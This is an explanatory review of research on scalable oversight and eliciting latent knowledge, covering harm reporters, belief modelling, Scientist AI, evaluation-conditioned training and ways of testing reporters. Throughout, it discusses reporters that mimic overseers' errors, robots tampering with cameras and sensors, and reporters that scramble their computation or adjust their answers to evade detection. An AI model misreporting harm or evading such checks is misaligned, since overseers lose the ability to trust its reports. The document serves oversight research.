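A verdict of "no damage" depends partly on what happened to the mug and partly on what the overseer could see. Ordinary training doesn't separate these two influences and scores the reporter on whether it agrees with the overseer. Developers can instead reason back from the verdict to what caused it, or tell the model how reliable each overseer was. They can also penalise reporters that compute their answers by predicting what a person would conclude, and test the finished reporter on episodes where they know the overseer was wrong.

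### Working back from a rating

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, and people who thought it had grasped the ball rated it highly. Standard training treats that rating as approval of hovering, but developers who know what the person believed can treat it as approval of grasping.

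To make this precise, Lang and Forré describe an episode s by a list of features, such as "grasped the ball", each with a strength. Write φ(s) for the true strengths, b(o) for the strengths that the person believes in after seeing the observations o, and R for the value that the person puts on each feature. Then

true value = φ(s) · R, rating = b(o) · R,

where the dot means multiplying each strength by its value and adding up the results. The developers know the ratings, φ and b, and solve for R.

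In one of the paper's examples, a code reviewer gives a working program a rating of 2 because they don't notice its security hole. If the reviewer never notices a hole in any program, the ratings are compatible with any value for security holes, even a positive one, and the developers might end up rewarding insecure code. But if the reviewer notices a hole in a second working program and rates it −8, the developers can infer that working code is worth 2 and a hole is worth −10. They can then calculate that the first program's true value is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the reviewer rated it 2.

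The general condition is that every episode's true feature list is a weighted sum of lists that the person has believed after some observation. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings then determine the true value of every episode. In practice, the person must at least sometimes notice each kind of harm that can occur.

Prior knowledge about the person's values can make up for missing observations. In another example, the person watches a hand and a button on a small grid from an angle that makes some mirror-image positions look the same. A value of +1 for pressing the button in one position and −1 in its mirror image would cancel out in every rating, so the developers can't rule these values out from the ratings alone. They can rule them out if they also know that the person values a scene and its mirror image equally.

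Nobody has an exact list of what a real overseer believes, so Lang and Forré prove that a substitute belief model is good enough if it meets the same condition and can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true belief model allows. They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model, using its internal state as the list of features. Developers would give the AI model only what the person saw and train a linear probe to predict the person's ratings from the model's internal state. They would then give the model the whole episode and apply the same probe.

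A harm reporter could use this method in the earlier experiment with the pan of wax. Developers would train the probe on latent states computed from the colour video alone, using the verdicts of people who watched that video as labels. In use, the probe would read latent states computed from both colour and infrared images. This would work only if the world model represents overheating the same way when the infrared camera reveals it as when the wax has visibly melted.

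Withholding data from the model isn't enough if the model understands the remaining evidence better than the person does. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, since a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal state. They haven't tested any of the proposal. The theory also assumes that an episode's value is a simple sum over features and that people can state that value as an exact number. The method still requires human ratings and a good model of what the raters believed.

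### Recording a verdict as a claim

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would contain two kinds of record. A *factual observation* can be a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a *communication act*, which records that somebody said something, with the source and the date. If a website says the Earth is flat, the training data would record only that the website said so.

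An overseer's verdict would enter the data as "The overseer said that the mug was intact." Whether the mug was intact is a separate, hidden variable. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that might account for each record. Whenever somebody claims x, these must include whether x is true. The system therefore has to estimate both what people say and whether it is true, and the developers can ask about either.

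Suppose a robot breaks the mug in 2% of episodes, and the overseer says "intact" for 40% of broken mugs and 99% of intact ones. After the overseer says "intact", the probability that the mug is broken is

(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.8%.

Now suppose the owner throws the mug away, which happens to 80% of broken mugs and 1% of intact ones. The probability that the mug is broken rises to about 40%. Ordinary training on the overseer's verdict would still use the label "no damage".

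This calculation requires the overseer's error rates, and verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate them. An overseer who never errs will report damage in 1.2% of episodes if 1.2% of mugs break, but so will one who misses 40% of breakages and never raises a false alarm if 2% of mugs break. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as puddles and discarded mugs.

Bengio and colleagues expect such evidence to favour the true explanation. A single fact, such as a crack in the mug, can account for the puddle, the discarded mug and a complaint from the owner, whereas a theory about what people say has to explain each remark separately. They argue for this expectation but list it as an assumption that developers should test. They also assume that a factual statement will keep its ordinary meaning in areas where nearly all the training data are claims.

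The theorem that a capable system will imitate a flawed evaluator doesn't apply directly here, because it concerns systems rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict. In this design, the system has to explain the verdict, but its answer about the mug doesn't have to match it.

Bengio and colleagues prove two main results under assumptions. One concerns unjustified confidence, such as when the system gives a statement a probability below 5% but an ideal reasoner with the same data would give it more than 10%. Such answers become vanishingly rare as training continues, provided that training brings the system's answers close to the ideal reasoner's on nearly all questions. The proof is short because these answers are off by more than five percentage points and the assumption already makes errors that large rare, so most of the difficulty is in satisfying the assumption.

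The other result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a serious harm with more than a set probability even when a safety filter screens its answers:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They don't calculate either number for an actual system. The bound also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data,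 such as a reporter overlooking hairline cracks.

Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting raw sources into the two kinds of record but don't give a complete algorithm. They also acknowledge that a network may contain knowledge it can't express as statements. This is a serious gap for a harm reporter because a robot's latent state consists of numbers, which somebody would still have to connect to a statement such as "the mug is cracked".

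Scientist AI would still depend on human claims for most of its evidence and on direct measurements as the basis for what it treats as fact. Developers would have to record only what each instrument showed. If a robot covers a moisture sensor, "The sensor read 0%" is a true record, but "The floor was dry" would treat the tampered reading as a fact about the floor.

### Telling the model who is judging

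Developers often know which evaluators had better evidence, even if they can't describe anyone's beliefs in detail. *Evaluation-conditioned training*, which Harris and colleagues introduced in August 2026, adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any in the data and hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

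One experiment used the addition task described earlier, in which more suggestible evaluators gave a higher reward for accepting a user's wrong answer. Each prompt now stated the evaluator's suggestibility. In the final test, the stated suggestibility was 0%, a level that never occurred in training.

The other test concerned political bias. The researchers trained a model on responses written from four editorial viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the viewpoint in each prompt. They then tested it on 1,350 new pairs of prompts with the description "UNBIASED". Both tests included a control in which the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the training examples:

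| | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Even-handed political responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |

The shuffled descriptions brought no improvement, so the gains came from the descriptions' content rather than the extra text. The gains on the addition task were unreliable, though. The model learned to respond strongly to the description in six of nine training runs but kept agreeing with users in the other three.

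In the political experiment, the descriptions undid only a little under half of the harm that the biased data had caused. Before any of this training, the same model gave even-handed responses 82.0% of the time, though it also refused to answer more often (8.7% of cases compared with 0.5%). An AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training data graded the responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as a guide to the direction of the effect.

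The addition task was easier than reporting harm. Its training data included less suggestible evaluators, for whom rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it. The model therefore had plenty of practice at rejecting wrong answers for these evaluators and only had to extend this to an even less suggestible one. A harm reporter's training data may not include any overseer who noticed the hidden damage.

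Developers could attach a description of the evidence to each verdict on a robot's episode, such as "one camera" or "three cameras and an inspection", and train a reporter to predict the verdicts. They could then ask it for the verdict of an overseer who saw everything. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 entries to a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), objects to proposals of this kind. The simplest way to predict verdicts from many overseers may be to model how the data set was produced. No real overseer saw everything, so a reporter that works this way has no sensible way to interpret a description of one who did. It might treat the description as a mistake in the records, or predict what the best overseer in the data would have said.

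Leaving out the descriptions doesn't help, because the reporter could then learn to imitate an overseer who is better than any in the data but would still be fooled by some kinds of tampering.

The method depends on verdicts from several overseers whose relative quality the developers know. It is most credible when the best of them had nearly complete evidence, because the reporter then has to extrapolate less.

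### Penalties on how the reporter works

All of these methods change the data or the question, but developers can also keep ordinary labels and penalize a property that a human simulator has and a direct translator lacks. The simplest penalties are on complexity and computation time, but as world models grow, the direct translator can become more complex and slower than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for differences that depend less on the size of the world model.

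The two reporters differ in when the information they need becomes available. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer once the world model has predicted the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the world model has also predicted the rip, because the rip determines what a person will conclude. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. They would also have to penalize it for its own computation. Otherwise, it could read only the world model's inputs and repeat the world model's computation itself.

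This penalty fails if the thief is careful. Suppose the thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are sure to think so will finish before the direct translator. If this shortcut ever saves time during training without causing errors, training may favour it.

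The penalty might discourage a reporter from using the world model's predictions about its overseers, since people usually react after the damage has happened. Christiano and colleagues doubt that blocking access to those predictions would solve the problem, because the reporter could learn its own model of how people reason, which may still be simpler than an honest translation. They therefore look for methods that would work even if the reporter does this.

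The direct translator also depends on the details of one particular world model, whereas the human simulator needs only the predicted video and the actions, so it would work with many world models. Developers could penalise reporters that work with many models. A human simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is connected to the expected world model and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. That check is easy if the world model is simple to describe, as a model based on a few physical laws might be.

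Contest entrants suggested looking for sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, the fake screen might go up faster each time, until in the tenth theft it appears between two frames of the video. The direct translator would report all ten thefts. The human simulator would report the first nine and then answer that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. A penalty for large changes in the answer after small changes in the latent state would therefore count against the human simulator. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a small change in the latent state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if a world model stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would be a small change, and the penalty would count against the direct translator for correctly changing its answer.

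### A correlation that gives the human simulator away

A human simulator's answers can be believable in every episode but still form an odd pattern across many episodes. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. The SmartVault succeeds 1% of the time, and in another 1% of cases it tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe.

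Let X be an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same location in a computer's memory. The world model has learned that X helps to corrupt the camera, so it predicts tampering in 49% of episodes with X. People can see X but don't know that it matters, so they still expect tampering in only 1% of these episodes. The diamond will therefore appear safe in about 50% of episodes with X, but people would expect it to appear safe in only 2%.

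When the human simulator predicts a video in which the diamond appears safe, it has to explain this as a person would. A person considers a successful defence and tampering equally likely, and either one is enough to explain the picture. The human simulator therefore divides the 50% evenly between them and almost never reports both:

| In episodes with X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
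|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | At most 0.5% | 6% |

Tampering and a safe diamond are unrelated in the direct translator's answers, as they are in the world model, but the human simulator almost never reports both in the same episode. Developers can look for this pattern by asking the reporter about many episodes and comparing the last two columns, without knowing the truth about any single episode.

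Penalizing suspicious correlations requires knowing which ones are suspicious. If the SmartVault tampered with the camera only after failing to stop a thief, tampering would never occur when the diamond was safe, and the penalty would count against an honest reporter. A human simulator may also produce a suspicious correlation of the opposite sign when people overestimate how often the diamond will appear safe.

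A dishonest reporter could learn to pass the check by starting with the human simulator's answers, searching for correlations that would look suspicious and adjusting the answers to remove them. In the example, it would report tampering and a successful defence together more often. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which could require running the huge world model many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could use a smaller model instead. If the world model were a trillion times the size of a person's model, one only twice the size of the person's might reveal the same mistakes with little computation. They say this argument is far from conclusive, and they think some other consistency check could still give the direct translator a large advantage.

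### The obfuscated human simulator

A human simulator must contain some description of how people reason, so several contest entrants proposed looking for that description. Developers could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. If the second model predicted accurately, the developers would conclude that the reporter was simulating people and penalise it.

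The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator that scrambles its own computation. It gives the same answers as before, but the second model can't extract anything useful about people from its internal activity, so the test would find no sign of human simulation in either this reporter or the direct translator. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that others can run it but learn nothing from its code, and much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals. Scrambling makes the reporter larger and slower, but a human simulator that started out much simpler and faster than the direct translator may still be simpler and faster.

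Two entrants proposed a stricter version of the penalty on reporters that work with many world models. It would also penalise a reporter if a small change would make it work with other world models. Scrambling defeats this version too, because it makes such a change as hard as building a new human simulator.

These counterexamples show that none of the penalties guarantees an honest reporter, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a scrambled human simulator unless the penalty favours one. Christiano and colleagues and the contest review both argue from hypothetical cases and report no experiments, so it is still unclear how much any of these penalties would help with a real robot's world model.

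The penalties depend on the same human verdicts, preferably from clear episodes, because a penalty has to outweigh what the reporter gains by copying mistakes in them. Consistency checks also depend on people to judge which patterns are implausible.

### Testing a reporter where the overseer is wrong

Whatever the training method, developers can test whether the reporter repeats the overseer's errors by using disagreement cases kept out of training. The labels for these cases must come from a better source than the overseer, such as a simulator's full state, an operator who deliberately hid the damage, or a thorough later inspection.

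Suppose the test set contains 100 episodes of each of four kinds, and the developers compare two reporters:

| Kind of episode | Overseer's errors | Reporter A's errors | Reporter B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Hidden damage | 100 | 92 | 18 |
| No damage, but looks damaged | 100 | 90 | 16 |
| No damage, looks fine | 0 | 2 | 14 |

Reporter A almost always makes a mistake when the overseer does and rarely makes one otherwise. Reporter B makes more mistakes than A when the overseer is right but far fewer when the overseer is wrong, so its mistakes are only weakly related to the overseer's.

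Reporter A would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. In the earlier set of 1,000 episodes, 900 had no damage, 80 had visible damage and 20 had hidden damage. At these error rates, A would make about 39 errors and B about 142, even though A would miss 18 of the 20 hidden breakages and B only about four. B would raise a false alarm in 126 of the 900 harmless episodes, though, so neither reporter is ready to use. But the developers now know that A needs different labels or a different training method, while B needs to become more accurate.

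Another possible explanation for Reporter A's result is that the world model does not represent hidden damage at all. To check this, developers can train a separate probe on true labels for other episodes with hidden damage. If the probe finds 85 of the 100 hidden breakages in the test set, the information was available and A failed to report it. If the probe does no better than guessing, a new sensor may help more than new labels.

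Bengio and colleagues suggest a related test for their own system, which uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. If a mug is broken but the damage is hidden from the overseer, a good system should answer yes to "Is the mug broken?" and no to "Will the overseer say that the mug is broken?" A system that gives the same answer to both is probably failing to distinguish the fact from the claim.

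The test set has to be fairly large. If a reporter catches all 50 hidden breakages in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 breakages without a miss.

Staged cases are the easiest to collect, but a reporter may have learned to recognise them and report accurately only on them. Developers can avoid this by inspecting a random sample of the episodes that the overseer approved. The overseer approved 920 of the same 1,000 episodes, and 20 of those had hidden damage, so finding 50 such episodes would take about 2,300 inspections. Staged cases are still useful for testing the reporter on a type of concealment that never appeared in training. For example, developers could train it on cracks turned towards the wall and test it on leaks behind the washing machine.

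Developers also need to hold back some test cases, because adjusting a reporter until it passes a test in effect trains it on that test.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also provides artificial test cases, which are language models built to withhold information that a weaker overseer would miss, so that other researchers can test ways of recovering it.

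This kind of test can't reveal mistakes that the better label source shares with the reporter. If an inspector uses a moisture meter that can't detect a slow leak inside a pipe joint, a reporter that has learned to predict the meter's readings and one that would have reported the leak will both pass.
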